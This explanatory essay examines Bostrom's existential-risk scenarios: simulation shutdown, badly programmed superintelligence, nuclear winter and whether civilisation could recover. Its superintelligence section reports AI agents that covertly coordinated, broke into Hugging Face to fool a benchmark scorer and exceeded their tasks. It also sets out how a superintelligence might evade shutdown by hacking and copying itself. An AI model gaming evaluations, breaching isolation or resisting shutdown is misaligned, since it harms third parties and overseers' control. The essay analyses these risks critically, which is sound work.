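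Under what Bostrom calls the "bland indifference principle", someone who knows that a fraction x of all people are simulated, but has no information about which ones, should have credence x in being simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 40% of the population has it, a person who hasn't been tested should be 40% confident of having it. He adds that if most people are simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, most people will win.

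### How likely the third alternative is

Bostrom concludes that one of the three alternatives holds, which is a much weaker claim than that people are simulated. Writers often miss this difference. For example, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, reports that Bostrom concluded that simulated beings would vastly outnumber biological ones. The philosopher Teruji Thomas points out that the simulation argument is not strictly an argument that we are simulated, though it suggests one.

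In 2003 Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which gives about a one in three chance of being simulated. He now says only that the probability is "substantial". The indifference principle does not support an even split because, as Bostrom stresses, it covers only uncertainty about which observer one is, not about which theory of the world is true. The one-in-three figure reflects only a lack of strong evidence for or against any of the alternatives. Bostrom has noticed that many people accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative is correct, but disagree about which one it is.

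### Objections to the premises

Bostrom's argument assumes that a computer could be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. Philosophers call this substrate independence. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects it, arguing that a simulation of a thing is not the thing, just as a perfect simulation of a kidney does not filter blood. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film or written description of a brain is not conscious, but argues that a physical machine might have the same internal organization of causes and effects as a brain, and that this organization may be what matters. The question remains unsettled. If no computer can be conscious, the argument fails, because anyone who is conscious can rule out being a program.

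Another objection is that a simulation would take too much energy. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. For simulators whose universe resembles this one, all three are impossible or require an astronomical amount of energy. Bostrom replies that simulators don't need to compute the physics, only to produce a believable reading when a physicist checks the detector. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's article in the same journal, and the essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* explains their complaint that the article does not address Bostrom's basic premise. The complaint seems fair, because a physicist could undermine that premise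 only by showing that simulating the brains takes too much energy, regardless of how much the neutrinos require.

An attempt to rule out simulation by logic has a similar weakness. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no algorithm can derive, and concludes that the universe is "definitely not a simulation". A published comment, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), replies that undecidable statements limit what people can prove about the world. They would prevent simulation only if computing the world's next state required solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this. In any case, an ancestor-simulation only has to reproduce what people experience.

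Birch (2013), in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects that Bostrom doubts some beliefs and trusts others without good reason. A person who might be simulated is supposed to question having real human hands, yet rely on what physicists in the same possibly simulated world have found out about computers. Bostrom answers with a dilemma. If people are simulated, the third alternative is true. If they are not, the evidence about computers is sound and the argument goes through. (The first half is a little quick, because being simulated oneself does not show that almost everyone is.)

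In *Are You a Sim?*, Brian Weatherson (2003) accepts for the sake of discussion that most human-like beings are simulated, and attacks only the indifference principle. Weatherson imagines a woman who spent last night listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka in a rocking chair and stubbing her toe, a combination almost nobody else has experienced. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who had that evening or a simulated person who did not. If 90% of people are simulated, about 90% are also sumans, because nearly all simulated people and almost no humans fit the definition. By the indifference principle, the woman should be 90% confident that she is simulated and 90% confident that she is a suman. But she knows she had the evening, so if she is a suman, she is human. She should therefore be 90% confident that she is simulated and 90% confident that she is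 human, which is incoherent.

The natural reply is that her evening is evidence about whether she is a suman, but not about whether she is simulated. Weatherson asks for a reason to treat the two cases differently and argues that no purely formal rule provides one. People who see real daggers may also have different evidence from simulated people who see simulated daggers, even if the experiences feel the same. Weatherson concludes that a person may reasonably be confident of being human even while knowing that most people are simulated.

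Weatherson (2004), in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, calls this "my refutation of Bostrom's argument". Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replies that Weatherson has misread the principle and has not addressed the arguments for it. By Bostrom's 2002 standard, the dispute is enough to keep shutdown on the list. But the objection also means that someone can accept the three alternatives without having to worry about shutdown.

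It is also hard to decide whom to count. Bostrom concentrates on ancestor-simulations because the people in them would be very like present people. He is less sure that the bland indifference principle covers very different minds. He also distinguishes the principle from the doomsday argument, in which people reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who will ever live, even though they know which century they are in. The principle applies only where people have no such information.

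### From being simulated to being at risk

If the chance that we are in a simulation is one in three, the chance of a shutdown is one third of the chance that the simulators would stop the simulation early. Estimating the latter requires guesses about what the simulators want, what resources they have and how they would react to events in the simulation.

Bostrom discusses computing demands more than any other reason for a shutdown. A posthuman civilization would use huge amounts of computing power, especially if it ran its own simulations, and the original computer would have to do all the work. In a March 2001 mailing list message, Bostrom thought there was a good likelihood that simulators would often end simulations that reached this stage. In the 2003 article, he said this would depend on whether the computing demands were prohibitive. He now also mentions that simulators could instead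 stop a civilization from using too much computing power, or end the civilization without ending the individuals in it.

If the simulators would shut down the simulation because a posthuman civilization takes too many resources to simulate, people could avoid a shutdown by never becoming posthuman. But that would be a crunch, and therefore also an existential disaster. In 2013 Bostrom also allowed for a shutdown after technological maturity, naming simulators as a possible cause of "subsequent ruination".

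Other writers have tried to predict when a shutdown would happen. According to one paper listed in Bostrom's guide, simulations will end when the technology to create them becomes widely available, around 2050, and planning beyond then is futile. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues say they think people probably live in a simulation that aliens are running to study global risks. They expect it to end soon after strong AI is created, because people would then start simulations of their own. These forecasts are weak evidence for any particular date because they add several guesses about the simulators to an argument that is already uncertain.

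It is also debatable whether a shutdown would be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. In an ancestor-simulation, the simulators are descendants of the original human race, so Earth-originating intelligent life would continue without the simulated people. The philosopher Preston Greene doubts that this makes a shutdown less bad than ordinary extinction, because ordinary extinction probably leaves intelligent life elsewhere too, and few people find that very comforting.

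### Hanson's advice

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) responds to an early draft of Bostrom's argument and appeared in the same journal as *Existential Risks*. Hanson reasons from the simulations that people enjoy today. His main example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, ordered by someone in the future for an evening's entertainment. The program might run for one night and include only the guests and whoever is visible from the windows. A guest who knew this would have no reason to save for retirement, and would want to keep the customer amused so that the party did not end early.

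Nobody knows which simulation they are in, if any, but Hanson argues that the possibilities tend to support similar advice. He suggests that people should live more for today, be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep the famous people around them happy. He also suggests caring somewhat less about others, because distant strangers may be crude copies without minds. Bostrom gives a reason to discount this last suggestion, which is that single-life simulations would have to be about 100 billion times as numerous as full ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in single-life ones.

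Most of this advice concerns how one person can stay in the program. For humanity, Hanson suggests making the world look as though it will become rich, because the simulators' own world presumably did. This conflicts with the worry about computing power, because simulators with little to spare would switch off a civilization on its way to posthumanity, while those who want an accurate history would welcome it.

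The computer scientist Hal Finney complained at the time that Hanson's essay contained 21 "ifs" and that everything depended on the simulators' motives. Hanson had suggested that it might be a problem if too few people thought they were simulated, but Walker, the journal's editor, replied that some experimenters might want to study people who had no idea. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound, but weak and partly outweighed by others. He advises people who might be simulated to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind.

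### Greene on simulations and experiments

Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that humans might provoke a shutdown by running ancestor-simulations or by looking for experimental proof that they are in one.

If every simulated civilization could run simulations of its own, the demand on the original computer would grow without limit. Programmers usually end a runaway program. Simulators could instead make the simulated world's computers fail, but this would spoil the results for a researcher who wanted to know how history might really have gone. Hanson thinks most simulations may be for entertainment. Greene thinks research is at least as likely a purpose, because finding out what caused the First World War would take a great many runs, while experiencing it would take only one or a few.

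Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate her own past millions of times. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running it is worth 1 to the real Margaret and −1 to a simulated one, and declining is worth 0. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so she should expect them to choose as she does. With a million simulations:

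value of running = (1 × 1 + 1,000,000 × −1) / 1,000,001 ≈ −1

She should therefore decline. This calculation follows evidential decision theory in treating her choice as evidence about where she is. Causal decision theory considers only what her choice would bring about, and some of its defenders say it gives no stable answer. The apparent danger of running the program rises and falls with her certainty that she will run it.

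If advanced civilizations reason like Margaret, they will not run ancestor-simulations, and people today are probably not simulated. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses this to argue for Bostrom's second alternative. Bostrom answers that a few exceptions would defeat the conclusion. With the figures in the first row of the table, reducing the share of civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations from 1% to 0.1% would still leave 99% of people simulated.

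Greene's more immediate concern is with experiments that test whether we live in a simulation. A team of physicists has proposed checking high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simple simulation. Greene compares this to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A negative result would prove very little, because a better simulation would show no such signs. If the physicists did find evidence of a simulation, the simulated history could diverge from any real one and lose its value for research. Greene thinks physicists would not accept even a 0.001% chance of disaster from a particle collider unless the rewards were extreme, and that they should apply the same standard to these experiments.

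Bostrom agrees that nobody should carry out a test that would give a clear answer, but he doubts that such a test is possible, since simulators could fake the readings. Neither of them objects to philosophical discussion, because people in an unsimulated world would have it too. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) similarly argues that thinking about simulations is a normal stage of cultural development, so simulators should expect it.

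Critics have also questioned whether proof would change history much. People would still worry about jobs, wars and the climate, and many already believe that somebody created the world. A faulty experiment could convince an unsimulated civilization that it was simulated, and simulators might want to know what would happen next. Simulators who suspected they were simulated too might find a successful test the most interesting result, and might even shut down worlds that never produced one.

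Greene correctly denies that the argument is a version of Pascal's wager, since it involves no infinite rewards or punishments. But it shares one difficulty with the wager, because simulators who punish discovery are only slightly more plausible than simulators who reward it. Greene's evidence for the punishing kind is how people do research and write software today, which is too little to show that the experiments are dangerous.

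### What the argument implies about the future

*Existential Risks* also uses the simulation argument as one of several indirect sources of evidence for estimating the total risk. Most people believe they are not simulated. If they are right, Bostrom argues, either humanity is almost certain never to become posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilization contains individuals who run large numbers of ancestor-simulations. He calls this conclusion pessimistic because it rules out many of the good futures people might otherwise hope for.

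Suppose, for illustration, that someone begins with these beliefs:

- 30% that humanity never becomes posthuman
- 20% that it becomes posthuman and runs few or no ancestor-simulations
- 50% that it becomes posthuman and runs a great many

Bostrom argues that only someone who believes they are probably simulated can believe in the last future. Someone who doubts this, and so gives the last future just a 1% chance, must split the other 99% between the first two. Keeping their original ratio of three to two raises the chance of never becoming posthuman from 30% to about 59%. But moving almost all of the last future's 50% to the second future leaves that chance at 30%. The argument does not determine which split is right, so it is weaker evidence of disaster than Bostrom's word "pessimistic" suggests.

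The second future might not be bad. Posthumans might ban ancestor-simulations because of the suffering in them, or find them dull. Bostrom doubts that a ban would be universal, because people generally think it good that the human race exists and because every advanced civilization would have to enforce the ban. He infers that a posthuman world probably would not contain many free and wealthy individuals with human desires. In his 2001 message, he told fellow transhumanists that their "naive" expectation of becoming posthumans who run such simulations had a negligible probability of coming true.

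In the first future, humanity might go extinct early, but it might also stay near its present level for a long time or collapse into primitive societies that last indefinitely. The argument therefore raises the probability of crunches as well as bangs.

If humanity came close to technological maturity and saw no great danger ahead, the first alternative would become less likely and the other two more likely. If people were about to switch on ancestor-simulations, that would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives, leaving only the third. By Greene's reasoning, people would also have the most reason to fear a shutdown at that point.

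## Badly programmed superintelligence

Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, just below the shutdown of a simulation. He suggests that the makers of the first superintelligence might give it the wrong goals by mistake, and that it could wipe out humanity in pursuing them if its far greater intellect made it powerful enough. He also includes a version among the shrieks, described in a single sentence, in which a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it.

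If a badly programmed superintelligence needs the matter or energy that keeps people alive, they die and the outcome is a bang. If it can achieve its goal without killing them, they live on in a world run for a mistaken purpose, which is a shriek. For instance, a machine programmed to maximize reported happiness would need people to report it, so it might keep everyone alive and permanently drugged.

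### The solar-system calculator

Bostrom does not spell out why a machine with a mathematical problem to solve would turn the solar system into a calculating device, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. The machine values the solution and nothing else.
2. More computing power makes a solution more likely, or brings it sooner.
3. Computers need matter, and the matter in the Earth and its inhabitants will do.
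4. The goal puts no value on anyone's life, so killing people costs the machine nothing.

The second step holds only if the problem is hard enough. A machine that could solve it quickly would have little reason to dismantle Jupiter for more computing power, unless its goal required it to keep checking the answer indefinitely.

In Minsky's version of the story, the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Bostrom left the problem unnamed. In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, he changed the goal to making paperclips, and the machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. This version is harder to escape because the machine can always make another paperclip, whereas it could eventually finish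 a proof. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them.

### Subgoals and supergoals

Bostrom describes the programmer's error as elevating a subgoal to a supergoal, and refers readers to Yudkowsky for the analysis. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defines a supergoal as something a mind values for itself, and a subgoal as something worth pursuing only because it leads to something else. For example, people get into the car to drive to work, and drive to work to earn money. If the office closes, they lose their reason for getting into the car.

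Yudkowsky illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has a desirability of 8.94. An event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so its desirability is:

0.83 × (23.75 − 8.94) = 12.29

If the desirability of A later falls to 19, that of E falls too:

0.83 × (19 − 8.94) = 8.35

Making E a supergoal would fix its value at 12.29 whatever happened to A. The machine would keep pursuing E after E had stopped being useful, and even if doing so destroyed what E was for.

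Yudkowsky sees two ways to reach what he calls the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. In one, the machine has good supergoals but fails to notice that its plan conflicts with them. He compares this to putting on shoes before socks. A simple safeguard would be to check how many grams of matter a plan affects, and to think much harder about plans that affect a lot. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as machines grow more intelligent. If they were a serious problem, researchers would first see many small failures in the laboratory.

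In the other, the programmers make solving the problem a supergoal, perhaps the only one, which is the error Bostrom has in mind. This goal leaves out the reasons for wanting a proof, including that there has to be somebody to report it to. Greater intelligence does not help, because the machine is making no mistake by its own standards. Yudkowsky thought that doing this outright would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He was more concerned about subtler versions, in which people trying to control an AI give it as an ultimate goal something they themselves want only as a means.

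Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom cites for the calculator story, is less alarmed by it than Bostrom's use of it suggests. He treats it as a fairly obvious design error and spends most of his text on how to build a machine that could recover from its programmers' errors.

### What the scenario assumes

The catastrophe needs four things to be true:

1. Somebody builds a machine with a vast intellectual advantage over people.
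2. That advantage gives it power over the physical world.
3. It has a mistaken goal, and achieving that goal would kill people or leave them under its control.
4. Nobody corrects or stops it in time.

Bostrom's four-sentence entry on badly programmed superintelligence offers little argument for the scenario. He writes of "when" people create a superintelligence, not "if", and cites forecasts by Moravec, Vinge and others. He openly assumes that intelligence brings power, and comes closest to defending this in his entry on uploads, where he suggests that a vastly superior mind could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. He gives one example of how the goal could be mistaken, and does not discuss whether the mistake could be corrected. He thought people would have to face these dangers eventually, and even wanted superintelligence early because it could help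 with other risks.

Critics have focused on people's chances to correct the machine. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument as a series of checkpoints. On this argument, a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. People could also keep it away from weapons and switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers.

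Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this would work once a superintelligence existed. Such a machine would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the best time to intervene is when deciding whether to build it, but people would have to recognize the danger in advance and agree to stop.

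This reply depends heavily on the assumption that intelligence brings power. Trading and hacking also take time and access, and each gives people a chance to notice. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability as only one of six conditions for this kind of disaster, along with autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A brilliant machine without access would first have to obtain it. The definition of superintelligence doesn't settle whether it could, because that depends on the particular computers and people involved.

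### Goals that nobody wrote down

Bostrom's word "programmed" suggests that someone writes the machine's objective directly. Developers of today's leading AI systems instead train neural networks, repeatedly adjusting them to produce more of the behaviour that scores well. Any goals the finished system has come from this training and may differ from those its developers intended.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes some small examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one, researchers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the training task was sensible, but the agent learned the wrong lesson. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the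 chests.

In the keys example, a subgoal became something like a supergoal without any programmer elevating it. A colleague might find an error in a written instruction by reading the code, but a trained network contains no such line, and researchers still struggle to work out a network's goals from its internal workings.

Language models also make Bostrom's calculator example less believable, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing and usually interpret requests as intended. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving moral reasons.

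Yudkowsky anticipated this point in 2001. He wrote that the Riemann story shocks people because they already know that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly, and that a machine that fully understood such judgments might not need crude restrictions. But he added that a machine would use its intelligence to become friendly only if it wanted to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving that it had succeeded. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness did not allow a break-in.

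OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

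OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags and to fail any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, and the flags alone would have been enough. Cotra also stressed, in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

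OpenAI cares about ExploitGym scores because they measure how well a model can hack. The agents pursued the score itself and harmed a company that had no part in the test. This is the most elaborate known case of AI systems pursuing a proxy for what their developers wanted. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks.

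The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report lists some less common motives, including obtaining shared infrastructure and login credentials. Theories of dangerous AI predict that machines will seek resources like these, which are useful for many purposes.

Those theories fit other behaviour less well. They usually predict that a machine will protect its existence, since it cannot achieve anything after someone turns it off. Yet some agents deliberately ended their own runs to show the others how the scorer responded. Some of the agents that took such risks expected to fail anyway, because they had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have. The agents also rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

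This evidence warrants caution, partly because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered one week of activity and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 95% of the activity came from one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The 700 attackers were therefore mostly copies of the same system talking to one another, and should not count as 700 independent cases. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also blamed the benchmark, which told agents to hack and then gave many of them tasks they could not complete honestly.

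### Famous problems solved without harm

One piece of evidence on the other side is that AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, the kind of task in Minsky's story, without anything like the catastrophe he imagined.

These results count against the idea that a hard enough problem will by itself make a capable machine dangerous. But they do not test Bostrom's scenario, in which the machine is far more intelligent than its makers in practically every field and has no goal except finding the answer. The computers people provided were also enough, so the systems had little to gain by taking more. Many of the agents in July, by contrast, had no honest way to succeed.

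Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway, and that exceptional performance on an intellectual task does not show that a machine could cause extinction. The July attack is good evidence that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal and get around attempts to isolate them, but it provides little evidence about whether a much more intelligent machine could overpower everybody. The proofs show great ability in one field, but they are little guide to how a system would behave if cheating or taking extra resources were the only way to reach its goal.

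### From having goals to seeking power

Many arguments for AI risk depend on "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will want some of the same things. Money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any purpose. Thorstad argues that people who use this idea often run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
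2. Many agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned, but that would not make it willing to overthrow humanity.

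Thorstad also criticizes attempts to prove the point mathematically. In the best-known theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) compare possible goals by shuffling the values an agent puts on different states of the world. In a simplified example, a machine can either shut down or stay on and choose among 99 other states. Shutdown comes first in only 1% of the possible rankings of these 100 states, so the other 99% favour staying on.

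Suppose a machine can also enter a place Thorstad calls Dreamland, but can never leave it. Dreamland contains 900 harmless states, in each of which the machine does something like counting sheep. One of these states comes first in 900 of every 1,000 possible rankings. If such counts predict behaviour, engineers could make most machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible machine would presumably see that all the sheep-counting states were much the same, in which case counting possible goals is a poor guide to what a real machine will do. Developers do not pick a machine's goals at random, just as it is not mere luck that a decent person doesn't enjoy robbing people.

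A defender of Bostrom could accept most of this. In the 2002 entry, Bostrom says that the makers of the first superintelligence might make a mistake, and that a single bad enough goal could be enough. He does not claim that most intelligent machines would seek power. A machine that valued only the solution to a problem would lack the other values that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. This reply justifies keeping the scenario on the list, but not ranking it above engineered viruses. The ranking depends on how likely anyone is to build such a single-minded machine, and training on human writing may make that less likely.

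The July attack counters Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o more directly. GPT-4o was discussing an imaginary case, while OpenAI's agents were carrying out a task and knowingly exceeded its limits to get a better score. A model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is therefore weak evidence that it will not take that action.

Still, breaking into a company is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence that machines would go that far. Swoboda and colleagues' explanation of why correction might fail can't serve as that evidence. They expect a misaligned superintelligence to resist being switched off or given new goals, because either would stop it from achieving its existing goals. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, so it assumes much of what Thorstad disputes.

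## Nuclear war, stagnation and permanent tyranny

Bostrom ranked nuclear holocaust second among the bangs, although he was not sure that even an all-out war would kill everyone. He gave four reasons for listing it:

1. A risk exists as long as people cannot be sure that such a war would leave survivors.
2. Nobody knew much about how a large nuclear war would affect the climate.
3. Other countries might start arms races and build more weapons than existed at the height of the Cold War. The world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, some ten times as much as its warheads contained.
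4. Civilization might collapse, and people living in Stone Age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal species.

The possibility of collapse now looks like the most important of these. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) describes the total as growing again. New START, the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

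### Nuclear winter

Most of the people who could die in a large nuclear war live far from any target. Burning cities would produce black soot, which intense fires could carry into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot and help keep it aloft for years. The Earth's surface would become darker, colder and drier, and harvests would fail. According to the review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cooling would begin within weeks and be greatest two to three years after the war.

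Robock and colleagues compare wars of different sizes. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. Famine after the smaller wars could threaten one to two billion people. A war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tonnes of soot, and about 6 billion people would starve.

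That last figure depends on what people do about food. Robock and colleagues assume that international trade stops, that nobody wastes food, and that people eat half of the livestock in the first year and most of the feed grown for the rest. They then assume each country's food goes to as many people as it can keep physically active, and count everyone else as starving. Their estimate omits fallout and the loss of fertilizer, transport and social order, so it could be too low. It could also be too high, because international cooperation could prevent many or even all of the famine deaths, according to a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues cited in the same review of the food system.

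Researchers using other climate models also find severe effects. In the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, a simulated regional war cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in the first year, with temperatures falling by around 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States. The disruption lasts about six years. Soot would also damage the ozone layer, though this would kill far fewer people than the famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over a century.

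### Whether the soot would rise

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, generally do not. According to a comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the Los Alamos position is that firestorms are very unlikely to form even where there is plenty to burn, so hardly any soot would rise high enough to matter.

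Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgment. Even a successful first strike makes little sense if smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests. The laboratories' scientists have suspected their opponents of wanting to promote disarmament. Both suspicions may be partly right, but neither helps predict how a modern city would burn.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, does not settle the matter. The committee ran no models of its own, and its instructions excluded fallout. It proposed more realistic scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than now exist. Some had also assumed that countries would use all their warheads, but the committee thought they would more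 likely use about half.

The National Academies also traced how uncertainty builds up from the choice of targets through the fires, smoke, climate and crops to society's response. They found the largest gaps in knowledge at the fires and the human response. Past city fires may be a poor guide to fires in a nuclear war because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

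Bostrom's remark that the climatic effects "are not well known" is therefore still true, but his ranking of nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction looks less secure. Even the estimate of 6 billion famine deaths would leave roughly 2 billion people, minus those killed in the explosions. Extinction would require something else to kill a very large number of survivors in many different places, so it is much easier to see how the war could end civilization than how it could kill everyone.

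### Whether survivors would rebuild

A collapse counts as a crunch only if it is permanent. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that a collapse might be permanent because people have already used the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach. But he also saw some hope of recovery, since survivors might have plenty of information about modern technology. In 2013 he wrote that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

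Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse*, estimates how long recovery would take if survivors had to start again as hunter-gatherers.

| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Radiocarbon dates and the archaeology of the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Records of 23 regions in a historical database |
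| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in agriculture |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming every stage succeeds. Jehn is much less sure how likely that is. Modern humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years but took up farming only near the end of that time, perhaps because they needed the unusually stable climate of the last 12,000 years or so. Complex societies then arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas, so this stage seems fairly likely to succeed. Industrialization arguably began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why.

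Survivors probably would not die out while they were trying. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any one year. Over 5,000 years that comes to less than 0.6%. Survivors of a nuclear war would also face a damaged environment, so their risk could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make extinction likely.

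With so much time, even a very difficult step might eventually succeed. If people had one chance to industrialize every 5,000 years, and each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, then over a million years:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes that people survive throughout and that each attempt is independent of the others. If the attempts failed because a ruler was hostile or nobody had the right idea, later generations might do better, but a shortage of coal would hinder every attempt.

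Missing coal is therefore the best candidate for the explanation Bostrom wanted. Metals are less of a problem because they survive use, and ruined cities would be full of refined steel and copper, whereas burning coal and oil uses them up. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell considered whether a society could industrialize with renewable electricity and sustainably grown wood instead of fossil fuels. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?*, he concludes that a slow version might be possible, but also that it might not be.

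Knowledge could make the second attempt easier than the first. Jehn points out that Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did, and lacked only the idea. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed, but it could also buy fuel and machines from those countries. Jehn expects a return to pre-industrial life within a few thousand years, but is unsure about anything beyond that. *Irrecoverable collapse* concludes that people should plan for a disaster from which humanity does not automatically recover.

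If recovery is this uncertain, Bostrom was too confident in 2002 when he said that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. Industrial countries would probably survive such a war. But a famine that threatened up to two billion people might lead to other wars, and even a small chance of permanent collapse counts as an existential risk under his definition.

### Progress that stops without a disaster

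Civilization could also stagnate while remaining intact. Besides the fundamentalist world government, Bostrom mentions that many regions have trouble building institutions that support growth, and that in many places progress has stopped or reversed for long periods. These are weak precedents for a permanent halt, because a stagnant country usually has neighbours that it can learn from or that eventually conquer it. A stagnant world would have no neighbours and would have to change from within, which is why a world government with advanced surveillance is the most worrying case.

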